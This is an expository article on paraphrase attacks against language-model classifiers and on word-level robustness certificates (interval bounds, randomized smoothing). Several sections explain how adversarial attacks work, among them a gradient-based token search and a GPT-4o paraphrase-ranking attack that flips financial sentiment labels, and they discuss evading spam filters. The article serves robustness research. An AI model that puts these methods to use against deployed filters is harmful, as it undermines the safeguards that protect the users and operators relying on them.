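# Paraphrase attacks on language models and the limits of word-level robustness certificates

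## What a robustness certificate promises and what a paraphrase attack does

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model gives the same output for every input in a stated set. The idea comes from image recognition, where the set contains every picture that differs from a given picture by a tiny amount in each pixel. Researchers extended it to text in 2019. For text, the set usually contains every version of a sentence that can be made by substituting, inserting, deleting or moving a few words. In a paraphrase attack, the attacker rewrites the whole sentence while keeping its meaning, looking for a wording that makes the model change its answer.

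*NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the difference could matter legally. Proposed laws would require a chatbot to admit it is a machine when a user asks. Users can ask in almost endless ways, such as "Are you a Robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?" A developer who has to comply wants a guarantee that covers every wording, including those nobody has written down yet. A proof about swapping a word or two in "Are you a Robot?" may fall far short of that guarantee.

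### Text classifiers

Most certificates for text concern classifiers. A text classifier is a function $f$ that takes a text $x$ and returns one label $f(x)$ from a fixed list, such as "spam" and "not spam". Take a one-line film review of 11 words:

> The plot is thin, but the cast makes it worth watching.

A sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, ought to return "positive" here.

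The traditional way to build a text classifier is to fine-tune an encoder, a network such as BERT or RoBERTa that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers). Engineers add a small layer that turns the vector into one score per label, then train the encoder and the new layer together on labelled examples.

A general-purpose language model can do the same job with no extra training. Maheshwari and Raina (2026), in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification*, write out the procedure. The prompt contains the text and asks which of the listed labels fits. The language model then computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The classifier keeps only the scores $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ of the $K$ label words, turns them into probabilities

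$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)},$$

and returns the label with the highest one. Probabilities obtained this way are more reliable than a number the model writes out on request, according to *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026). There is a catch, though: the order in which the prompt lists the labels can affect the answer. So the function $f$ includes the prompt, and a proof about $f$ no longer applies once somebody edits the instructions.

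The two designs have similar accuracy on IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) measured 94.8% accuracy for a fine-tuned RoBERTa and 96.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a few examples in its prompt. The estimated cost of classifying a million reviews was about $33 for RoBERTa and $2,120 for Claude. That price difference helps explain why high-volume filters still use small encoders.

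### The definition, and the set it depends on

Fix a classifier $f$ and a text $x$, and let $S(x)$ be the perturbation set, meaning the set of altered versions of $x$ that somebody wants covered. A certificate for $f$ at $x$ is a proof that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \in S(x).$$

A certificate's value depends on the definition of $S(x)$. Every classifier has a certificate if $S(x)$ contains only $x$, so such a certificate is worthless. If $S(x)$ contains every possible text, only a classifier that always returns the same label has one. Useful definitions lie between these extremes, and two certificates with different sets can be hard to compare even when both papers call their result "certified robustness".

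One way to define the set is to list the allowed replacements for each word. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) give each word a list of similar words, and $S(x)$ contains every combination of choices from those lists. For the film review, "thin" might have "slight" on its list and "watching" might have "seeing". The median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ such combinations.

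Another way is to set a limit on distance. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which their words differ:

$$d_H(x, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[x_i \neq x'_i].$$

Changing "thin" to "slight" and "watching" to "seeing" gives a Hamming distance of 2. *CluCERT* (2025), a certification method for language models, works with sets of texts that differ from the original in at most $d$ words. The certified radius is the largest $d$ for which the method can prove that the label does not change.

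Hamming distance is undefined for texts of different lengths, so a certificate based on it no longer applies if an attacker inserts a single word. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) instead uses edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Deleting "but" from the review gives an edit distance of 1. The paper's set contains every text within $r$ edits of $x$.

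A deployed filter receives text that an attacker may already have altered, and it never sees the original. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) therefore certifies over the inverse set, which contains every original that could have produced the received text. With Hamming distance, or edit distance with all three operations allowed, this is the same as the set of texts an attacker could produce from the received text, because the distance from $x$ to $x'$ equals the distance from $x'$ to $x$. With replacement lists, the two sets can differ, because "slight" can be on the list for "thin" while "thin" is missing from the list for "slight".

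The definition also does not require the prediction to be correct. A classifier that labels the film review and every variant in $S(x)$ negative has a valid certificate, even if the review is positive.

### Why a failed attack is not a certificate

Researchers usually check robustness by attacking the model and counting how often the attack works. One $x'$ in $S(x)$ with a different label is enough to refute the claim of robustness at $x$, but a failed attack shows only that this attack, with this much search, found nothing. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) states that attacking a model can show the presence of adversarial examples (altered inputs that fool it) but "never the absence". Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, add that the resulting score can become outdated if someone publishes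 a better attack.

Training against known attacks has a similar weakness. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained spam detectors on altered messages and then tested them on kinds of alteration left out of training. Protection carried over almost completely to alterations of the same family, but dropped sharply against attacks that tamper with the text's encoding, for example by replacing a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet. A detector's good results against known attacks can therefore mislead, because the training does not guarantee protection against a new family.

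Jia and colleagues measured the gap between testing and proof. They trained the same type of network on IMDB in three ways. For each version, an attack that searches for harmful combinations of substitutions gave an upper limit on the share of reviews that the model gets right under every allowed substitution, and a proof method gave a lower limit.

| Training | Accuracy under attack (upper limit) | Accuracy with proof (lower limit) |
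|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Extra training on random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Training designed to make the proof succeed | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true figure for the network in the bottom row is known to within a percentage point. For the one in the middle row, it could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. A better attack might break nearly every review, or the proof method might be too crude for a network that wasn't trained with it in mind. The tighter result came with lower accuracy on unaltered reviews (81%, against 89% for the standard network) and slower training, with each pass through the data taking two to four times as long. Running the proofs on 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking the same reviews took more than three hours.

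### Soundness, probability and certified accuracy

A certifier is a program that examines $f$ and $x$ and returns "certified" or "not certified". It is sound if it never returns "certified" when $S(x)$ contains a text with a different label. It is complete if it returns "not certified" only when such a text exists. A certificate is worth having only if the certifier is sound. Completeness is usually impractical because exact verification of neural networks is NP-complete, and in practice the running time grows very quickly with network size. Li, Xie and Li (2020) therefore warn in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that "not certified" may mean either that the model is fragile at $x$ or that the method is too loose to prove it robust.

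Some certifiers are deterministic. For instance, they may compute the range that each value inside the network can take over the whole set. Their certificates are mathematical proofs if the arithmetic is exact. But computers round numbers, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the radius that is sound in exact arithmetic from the radius that an implementation outputs. An attacker can exploit the difference.

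Other certifiers are probabilistic. They classify many randomly altered copies of the text and base the certificate on the vote, so an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. The method guarantees only that this happens with probability at most $\alpha$. Huang and colleagues use 95% confidence, or $\alpha = 0.05$, while Mangal and colleagues report that entries on a public leaderboard for image classifiers are usually expected to use at least 99.9%. Over a thousand certificates, 95% confidence allows about 50 false ones and 99.9% allows about 1.

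The 95% probability refers to the certifier's random sampling, not to the share of texts in $S(x)$ for which the label holds. When the sampling goes as it should, the certificate covers every text in the set, including the one a clever attacker would pick. A guarantee that covered only 95% of the texts would be much weaker.

To summarise a whole test collection, researchers use certified accuracy, the share of texts for which the label is correct and the certifier answers "certified". With $n$ texts $x_i$, correct labels $y_i$, and $C(x_i) = 1$ standing for "certified",

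$$\text{certified accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } C(x_i) = 1].$$

When the set grows with a radius, certified accuracy falls as the radius rises, so a figure quoted without its radius is not very informative. *AdaptDel* (2025) reports a curve, on the grounds that a single number would hide too much.

Mangal and colleagues prove that expected accuracy cannot fall below certified accuracy, however an attacker alters the inputs within the permitted sets. The theorem assumes that the correct label never changes inside $S(x)$. This assumption is close to harmless for images with invisibly small pixel changes, but it is substantial for text, because changing a single word can reverse the correct label.

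### Three levels of change

Attacks on text differ in how much they alter at once. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) sorts them into character-level, word-level and sentence-level attacks.

A character-level attack changes letters. For example, replacing the "o" in "worth" with the Cyrillic letter that looks identical gives the computer a different string, but a human reader notices nothing. A word-level attack changes whole words and keeps the rest of the sentence, as when "thin" becomes "slight". Jia and colleagues found that one of their ordinarily trained networks correctly labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

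A sentence-level attack rewrites the sentence as a whole. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) attacked sentiment classifiers for Bangla by either running each sentence through a paraphraser, a program that rewords text, or translating it into English and back. An attack counted as a success if the classifier had labelled the original correctly and gave the new version a different label. To preserve meaning, they required a similarity score of at least 0.7 from a separate network, a practical filter that doesn't prove the two sentences mean the same thing.

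Their sentence-level attacks were weaker than established word-level ones, the strongest of which flipped 54.2% of the labels it targeted. But the comparison is uneven, because the paraphrase attack tried one rewording per sentence, while the word-level attacks queried the classifier repeatedly to find its weaknesses. For certificates, the new sentence's distance from the original also matters, not just the success rate.

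Here is a paraphrase of the film review, in 8 words:

> Strong performances rescue a film with little story.

It shares no word with the original. And here is a near-copy that means something else:

> The plot is thin, but the cast makes it barely worth watching.

The recommendation has become something close to a warning. The distances, counted in words and ignoring punctuation and capitals, run the wrong way:

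| Version of the review | Hamming distance | Edit distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic "o" in "worth" | 1 | 1 | same |
| "slight" for "thin" | 1 | 1 | nearly the same |
| "Strong performances rescue…" | undefined (lengths differ) | 11 | roughly the same |
| "barely" before "worth" | undefined (lengths differ) | 1 | different |

The 11 edits are eight word replacements and three deletions, and 11 is the minimum because none of the original words remains.

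Readers can disagree about whether two sentences mean "roughly the same" thing. "Strong performances" praises the actors a little more openly than the original does, so a strict reader could deny that the two sentences are equivalent. Mangal and colleagues, writing about images, doubt that anyone can specify a general notion of semantic similarity precisely enough to certify it. Does the eight-word review lie inside any of the sets that existing certificates cover? If not, how could one define a set $S(x)$ that contains every paraphrase of a text but excludes the version with "barely"?

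## How paraphrases change the output of language models

Published estimates of how often a paraphrase changes a model's answer range from almost never to more than half the time. They vary partly because some models are more fragile than others, but also because researchers measure different things. Some test one random paraphrase of each text, some test several and check whether any of the answers disagree, and others search for the paraphrase that most hurts the model's performance. Researchers also differ in how carefully they check that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

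### Early sentence-level attacks

A sentence-level attack needs a set of rewordings to search and a way to keep the meaning the same. Three attacks published between 2018 and 2021 do both in quite different ways.

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) searched over sentence structures. Their network takes a sentence and a target structure, given as the top levels of a grammatical parse tree, and produces a paraphrase with that structure. For the film review, a structure that opens with a subordinate clause might give "Although the plot is thin, the cast makes it worth watching." The attacker tries a list of common structures and keeps any paraphrase that changes the classifier's label. The paraphrases preserve meaning mostly because of the training data, which consists of millions of sentence pairs, each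 made by translating a foreign sentence into English and pairing the result with the existing English version. The paraphrases are therefore about as faithful as those translations.

In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) searched for rewriting rules. They generated candidate paraphrases by translating texts into other languages and back, kept those that changed a model's prediction, and looked for small recurring edits, such as replacing "What is" with "What's". They used a score based on translation probabilities to remove implausible paraphrases. People then read the remaining rules and rejected any that altered the meaning. Each decision applies to every text the rule covers, so careful checking is practical.

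Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, searched over a probability distribution. For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, their attack adjusts a table $\Theta$ with $n \times V$ entries, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at every position. In outline, it solves

$$\min_{\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P_\Theta}\big[\ell_{\text{attack}}(x') + \lambda_1\, \ell_{\text{fluency}}(x') + \lambda_2\, \ell_{\text{meaning}}(x, x')\big].$$

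The attack term is small when the classifier gets $x'$ wrong, the fluency term is small when a language model assigns $x'$ a high probability, and the meaning term is small when the embeddings of $x$ and $x'$ are similar. Drawing a word at random has no gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation during the search and draws real texts from the finished table afterwards. Because meaning is only one term in the sum, a large enough reduction in the attack term can outweigh a change in meaning. The table also has exactly one token per position, so the attack cannot add or drop tokens and has little room to restructure a sentence.

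Today an attacker can simply ask a general-purpose language model for paraphrases. Most of the recent measurements below used one.

### Average drop, worst of k, and attack success

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ a text with correct label $y$, and $x'$ a random rewording of $x$ returned by a paraphraser. At least three different measures are called "robustness to paraphrase", and they can give very different values for the same classifier.

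The average drop compares accuracy on the original texts with accuracy on one random paraphrase of each:

$$\Delta = \Pr[f(x) = y] - \Pr[f(x') = y].$$

Worst-of-$k$ accuracy counts a text only if the classifier gets all $k$ of its paraphrases right:

$$A_k = \Pr[f(x'_1) = y \text{ and } \ldots \text{ and } f(x'_k) = y].$$

The attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled texts for which an attacker finds a paraphrase that the model labels differently. It depends on how many candidate paraphrases the attacker tries, how well the search picks them, and how strict a filter they must pass.

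Two classifiers can have the same average drop in accuracy but differ greatly in how easily an attacker can fool them. Suppose both label 95% of originals and 95% of random paraphrases correctly, so the average drop is zero for each. If the first classifier's errors always fall on the same 5% of texts, whatever the wording, its $A_{25}$ is also 95%. If the second classifier's errors fall independently across paraphrases, it labels all 25 paraphrases correctly for only $0.95^{25} \approx 28\%$ of texts, so an attacker who can try 25 wordings will usually find one that it misclassifies.

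A small average drop is therefore only weak evidence that anyone could certify a classifier over a set of paraphrases.

### One random paraphrase

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) measured the average drop in accuracy when questions from ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, were reworded. The test used about 300 questions from the easy part of ARC and 299 from the hard part. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each answered questions that the other had reworded, with the answer options unchanged. Accuracy fell for both models on both parts, by 0.06 to 0.10. The largest fall was Mistral's on the easy questions, from 0.84 to 0.74.

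A fall in accuracy of 0.06 on 300 questions means 18 fewer correct answers. More than 18 answers went from right to wrong, because a minority of paraphrases turned a wrong answer into a right one. Navarro Carranza suggests that the models may have partly memorised the original questions during training, but did not test this.

A broader test found much smaller losses for seven of its eight models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in many ways and gave them to six open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which both date from 2025 and have since been overtaken by newer models. GPT-4o paraphrased each question in three ways: by changing words, by changing sentence structure, and without any rule. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for five of the eight models, with no worked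 examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original | New words | New structure | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 69.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 46.7 |

Paraphrasing hardly changed the scores of three of these models, and the smallest one improved. GPT-5 lost about five points under every kind of paraphrase. But it also lost 3.7 points when the researchers only added spaces around punctuation marks, so the drop may have little to do with paraphrasing itself.

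*Brittlebench* is known for reporting a loss of up to about 21%, which matches the 21.6 points that Llama 3.1 8B lost when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. Paraphrase did not cause a loss that large, and it did less harm than typos and stray spaces. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, lost 6.5 points when the prompt contained runs of extra spaces.

Romanou and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the mild result. The models may cope well with rewording, or a language model's paraphrases may make questions easier because they use the standard, predictable English that models handle best. The second explanation matters for security because an attacker has no reason to write that way. Rewording can also improve performance. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, raised scores by about 6% on three tasks, including summarisation,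 by having a model reformulate the instructions. When some rewordings raise scores and others lower them, the effects partly cancel out in the average.

### What the split of variance adds

Romanou and colleagues also looked beneath the averages. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if a model answers question $i$ correctly under alteration $j$, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these results splits into two parts:

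$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_j[Y_{ij}]\big)}_{\text{some questions are harder}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\big]}_{\text{the same question flips}}.$$

A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds nothing to the second part of the variance. If a model answers half the questions correctly in every version and the other half correctly in 50% of versions, its accuracy is 0.75 and the total variance is $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$. The questions with varying results contribute $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$, or two thirds of the total, even if every version of the test yields the same overall score.

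Flipping accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial models. These shares include the effects of typos, padding and every other alteration as well as paraphrase. The researchers ran each version only once, so the shares also include ordinary randomness in the models' answers, and the researchers therefore treat them as upper bounds.

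*Measured or Real?* (2026) records 15 models' answers to 2,365 easy ARC questions under 32 prompt configurations and divides the variation in overall accuracy among wording, option order, the number of worked examples and a remainder. Among four small Qwen models, wording's share ranged from 19% to 71%. For the model whose accuracy varied most, by 26 points, the number of worked examples accounted for 73% of the variation. A measure of general "prompt sensitivity" may therefore include a lot of paraphrase sensitivity or very little.

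### Several wordings of the same question

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, along with five paraphrases of each question written by GPT-4o mini. Averaged over all models, accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and fifth paraphrases, while the models' benchmark scores on the original wording averaged about 0.59. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 models did worse on paraphrased questions, five stayed about level and one improved. The ranking of the models barely changed.

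The results are less reassuring for individual questions. On average, a model gave at least two different answers to between 15% and 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, and three or more to at most about 5.5%. These figures differ from worst-of-$k$ accuracy because they also count switches from one wrong answer to another, but they show the same pattern, in which each additional wording reveals more questions on which the model changes its answer. Letting the models reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts made them about 7% less consistent.

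A model can also be perfectly robust to paraphrase but useless, if it chooses the same option number every time. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, accuracy and consistency were positively correlated (0.79), but among smaller models the correlation was negative (−0.51). Several of the weakest models have almost identical scores on every benchmark, between 0.22 and 0.27, as they would if they always chose the same option number.

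The closest evidence for the best current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. Its 544 text and image prompts were arranged in families of four. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated run and every variant in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

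Only part of that fall can come from rewording. The variants change objects and layout as well as wording, according to Faisal, and repeated runs of the same prompt can give different answers. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The questions were also selected to be hard, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. Still, a model that is right 97% of the time on single prompts is noticeably less reliable across a whole family of variants.

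### An adversary who searches

Can Türetken and Leippold (2026) attacked two classifiers that sort financial news into positive, negative and neutral: FinBERT, a small encoder, and FinGPT, a language model adapted to finance. In a review of the study, tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, sets out the procedure. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence. The attack then scores each one by a ratio of two similarities,

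$$\text{score}(x') = \frac{\operatorname{sim}_{\text{GPT-4o}}(x, x')}{\operatorname{sim}_{\text{target}}(x, x')}.$$

A high score means the paraphrase is close to the original in GPT-4o's representation but far from it in the target classifier's. GPT-4o checks that the sentiment is unchanged, and the attacker tries the top three candidates on the classifier. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) later gave a geometric theory of this disagreement between two models.

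The review calls the attack black-box, meaning that the attacker needs no access to the classifier's internals, whereas *Battle of Transformers*, a working paper by Leippold and Turetken (2024), calls it white-box. The attack needs no gradients, but computing the ratio requires the target's embeddings, so an attacker who can see only the classifier's labels could not compute it directly.

On Financial PhraseBank, which FinBERT was trained on, the attack cut FinBERT's accuracy from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. It changed FinBERT's label on 30% of the sentences. On two datasets outside the training data, it changed 54% and 50% of FinBERT's labels, while the percentages for FinGPT were in the low forties. FinGPT's errors were mostly changes from positive to neutral, whereas FinBERT often switched from positive to negative, which would be worse for anyone trading on the output.

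Both classifiers relied on words such as "rose" and "up", so some paraphrases succeeded by giving the same two figures without them. FinBERT also treated "fell" as bad news even when a loss fell, and it labelled a neutral forecast negative when the forecast said that sales would "fall between" two amounts. These two FinBERT errors each depend on a single word, so a sentence-level search can find a word-level weakness.

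Other searches do still more damage. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, report a 93.4% success rate against financial models such as FinBERT, using an attack designed to maximize impact while keeping the language natural. These rates are far above the average drops on general benchmarks, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the adversary from that of the targets, which are narrower and often smaller models.

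### Did the paraphrases keep the meaning?

When a paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, a different answer from the model is not an error. If many of the paraphrases counted as successful attacks change the meaning in this way, the figures above overstate the problem.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge texts altered by two well-known attacks that replace words with near-synonyms. The altered texts often failed to keep the original meaning, and 38% of them introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers tightened the attacks' similarity thresholds until human judges agreed that the meaning survived, the attacks' success rate dropped by more than 70 percentage points.

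Those attacks used fixed rules for choosing synonyms, and current paraphrasers produce much better English. But rewording a whole sentence also allows more kinds of error. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) lists candidate paraphrases of one sentence about job cuts. Two of them cannot both be faithful to the original, because one says the company is eliminating "at least ten jobs" and the other says it is cutting "a maximum of 10 jobs".

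Researchers often filter paraphrases with BERTScore, which compares two texts by the embeddings of their words. In *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023), attack texts with low scores differed clearly in meaning from their originals, so a low score is a useful sign that a paraphrase has changed the meaning. A high score is less reliable evidence that the meaning stayed the same. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) found many high-scoring paraphrases whose sentiment had shifted a lot, which is the change a filter needs to catch when the target is a sentiment classifier.

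The recent studies vary widely in what they checked:

| Study | Check on meaning | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Navarro Carranza | Output is non-empty, new and long enough | Manual reading found some added or missing information; no count |
| Lunardi and colleagues | Indirect argument from the models' answers | None; planned as future work |
| Romanou and colleagues | Ratings on a five-point scale | Three experts; about 98% of ratings were 4 or 5 |
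| Can Türetken and Leippold | GPT-4o confirms the sentiment | None in the procedure described |

The objection applies most strongly to Navarro Carranza's result. None of the automatic checks tests whether a paraphrase preserves meaning, and the net loss was 18 questions in 300, so a modest number of faulty paraphrases could produce much of the effect.

Lunardi and colleagues argue that their paraphrases must be sound because the number of distinct answers rises steadily as they add wordings. That argument is weak because the number of distinct answers in a growing collection can never fall, and a paraphrase that changed the question would also raise it. Their finding that the first and fifth paraphrases give equal accuracy is better evidence, but it shows only that neither is worse than the other.

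The *Brittlebench* ratings are the strongest human check of the four. If about 2% of the paraphrases are doubtful, faulty wording cannot explain GPT-5's loss of five points, though it could explain many of the changes of less than one point. The same study reports that 99.8% of altered questions keep all the necessary information, but that figure comes from a language model's verdicts on typos, deleted words and split or merged words, not on paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues call an alteration "semantics-preserving" if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains what is needed to find it, so an alteration can qualify even if it slightly changes the question's meaning.

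In the financial attack, GPT-4o both writes the paraphrases and approves them, so the results depend entirely on its judgment. *Brittlebench* gives some idea of how reliable such a judge is. GPT-4o's quality ratings matched the rounded average of the three experts' ratings 83% of the time, but the rank correlation was only 0.45, partly because nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale. GPT-4o would probably catch gross errors and miss some subtle ones.

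Subtle paraphrasing errors matter more when an attack searches through many candidates. Suppose 2% of a paraphraser's outputs change the meaning. A single random paraphrase will almost always preserve it, but a set of 25 has a 40% chance of containing at least one error ($1 - 0.98^{25} \approx 0.40$). Paraphrases that change the meaning are also especially likely to change the label, so an attack that looks for changed labels disproportionately selects the paraphraser's mistakes. Human judges therefore need to read the successful attacks, because a random sample of all paraphrases will contain a smaller share of errors. At the same 2% error rate, three random candidates would include an error only 6% of the time, well below the 30% of labels that changed for FinBERT. However, the true error rate among the attack's three candidates could be higher because it picks them by score.

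People also sometimes change their answers when a question is paraphrased. On a test of questions about values, *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that humans gave the same answer across paraphrases about 85% of the time, one language model about 90%, and eight others 100%. This suggests that some pairs that researchers count as paraphrases seem like slightly different questions to ordinary readers. But questions about values have no answer key, and people may be undecided about them, so the 85% figure does not justify similar inconsistency in a spam filter.

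## How word-level certificates are proved

Perturbation sets are usually too large to check text by text, so researchers use two other methods. One is to calculate, for each number inside the network, a range that contains its value for every input in the set. The other is to replace the classifier with a vote over many randomly altered copies of the text, and to prove that a few edits cannot change the result.

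### Interval bounds

Jia and colleagues build each word's list of replacements from up to eight of its nearest neighbours in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart. They use a language model to remove any replacement that would make the sentence much less likely. They build the lists once, from the original sentence, whereas an earlier attack allowed replacements of replacements, so a word's meaning could change a lot. If $L_i$ is the list at position $i$, including the original word, then $S(x) = L_1 \times L_2 \times \cdots \times L_n$.

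The network first turns each word $w$ into an embedding $\phi(w)$. For each position $i$ and each coordinate $j$ of the embedding, the certifier records the smallest and largest value on the list:

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in L_i} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in L_i} \phi(w)_j.$$

These limits define a box around the embeddings at each position. If every word of the 11-word film review had eight alternatives, there would be $9^{11}$ possible texts, or about 31 billion, but computing the boxes would require only 99 embeddings.

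The certifier then pushes the boxes through the network one layer at a time. It describes a box by its centre $m = (\ell + u)/2$ and its half-width $r = (u - \ell)/2$. A linear layer computes $Wv + b$ from its input $v$. Each coordinate $v_j$ lies within $r_j$ of $m_j$, so it can move output number $k$ by at most $|W_{kj}|\, r_j$. Adding up over the coordinates gives the next box:

$$\text{centre } Wm + b, \qquad \text{half-width } |W|\, r,$$

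where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights.

Other layers need their own rules. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never decreases when its input increases, so the certifier applies it to the two limits. When a network multiplies two uncertain numbers, the smallest and largest possible results are among the four products of their limits. Attention layers use softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to one. A word's weight is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and the other scores are at their lower limits. Jia and colleagues derived the rules for multiplication and softmax. These rules extended the method to attention and to LSTMs, networks that process text word by word.

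The last layer gives an interval for the final score. If scores above zero mean "positive" and the whole interval lies above zero, every text in $S(x)$ gets the label "positive". The calculation uses no sampling, so there is no failure probability.

### Loose boxes and training that tightens them

A box also contains points other than the words it was drawn around. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, "thin" is at $(1, 2)$, "slight" is at $(2, 1)$, and a layer adds the two coordinates. Both words give 3. But the box runs from 1 to 2 in each coordinate, so the rule gives a centre of 3, a half-width of 1 and an interval from 2 to 4. If the label changed below 2.5, certification would fail because the corner $(1, 1)$, which belongs to no word, gives 2.

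Slack like this can build up from layer to layer. The LSTM of Jia and colleagues reached 63.0% certified accuracy on IMDB, against 74.2% for their convolutional network, and they suggest that the LSTM's long chain of computations amplifies the slack. The intervals become useless for a network as deep as BERT. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried the method on BERT in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* and list the result as "N.A.", because the bounds grow exponentially with depth.

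For small networks, training can remove most of the slack. The interval calculation also gives an upper limit on the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, over all texts in $S(x)$. Jia and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and this limit:

$$(1 - \kappa)\,\text{loss}(x) + \kappa\,\text{upper limit of loss over } S(x).$$

The network then learns weights for which the crude bounds are good. Training starts with small boxes and gradually grows them to full size, and skipping this warm-up lowered the convolutional network's certified accuracy by 5 points. Passing each word's pretrained embedding through one trainable layer before computing the box mattered more, because it lets training move synonyms to positions where a box fits them tightly. Without that layer, no convolutional network got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

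In 2019 this was a big advance, because proven accuracy was within a percentage point of accuracy under attack. The attack often succeeded against an ordinarily trained network through many small substitutions, but against the certified network it either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed.

Giving all synonyms the same embedding would make the network robust to substitution by construction, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. If "good" must share an embedding with its neighbours, it must also share one with their neighbours, and so on. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would end up with a single embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier could hardly work with that. Lists avoid the problem because they don't require near-synonymy to carry over from one pair of words to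 the next, which it doesn't.

### Voting over random copies

The second family of proofs treats the classifier $f$ as a black box. Let $T(x)$ be a randomly altered copy of $x$, and let $p_c(x)$ be the probability that $f$ labels such a copy $c$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label with the largest share of the vote:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, p_c(x), \qquad p_c(x) = \Pr[f(T(x)) = c].$$

The proof rests on overlap. Suppose someone can generate random copies of $x$ and of an altered text $x'$ in pairs, such that the two copies in a pair are the same string with probability at least $1 - \Delta$. On identical strings $f$ gives identical labels, whatever kind of classifier it is. So no label's share can differ between $x$ and $x'$ by more than $\Delta$. If $p_A$ is the winner's share at $x$ and $p_B$ the runner-up's, the winner loses at most $\Delta$ and the runner-up gains at most $\Delta$.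 The label therefore cannot change if

$$p_A - p_B > 2\Delta.$$

Most of the methods below choose $T$ so that $\Delta$ is small for the edits of interest. A certifier cannot compute the shares exactly, so it estimates them from a sample and uses cautious confidence limits. This estimation introduces the failure probability $\alpha$.

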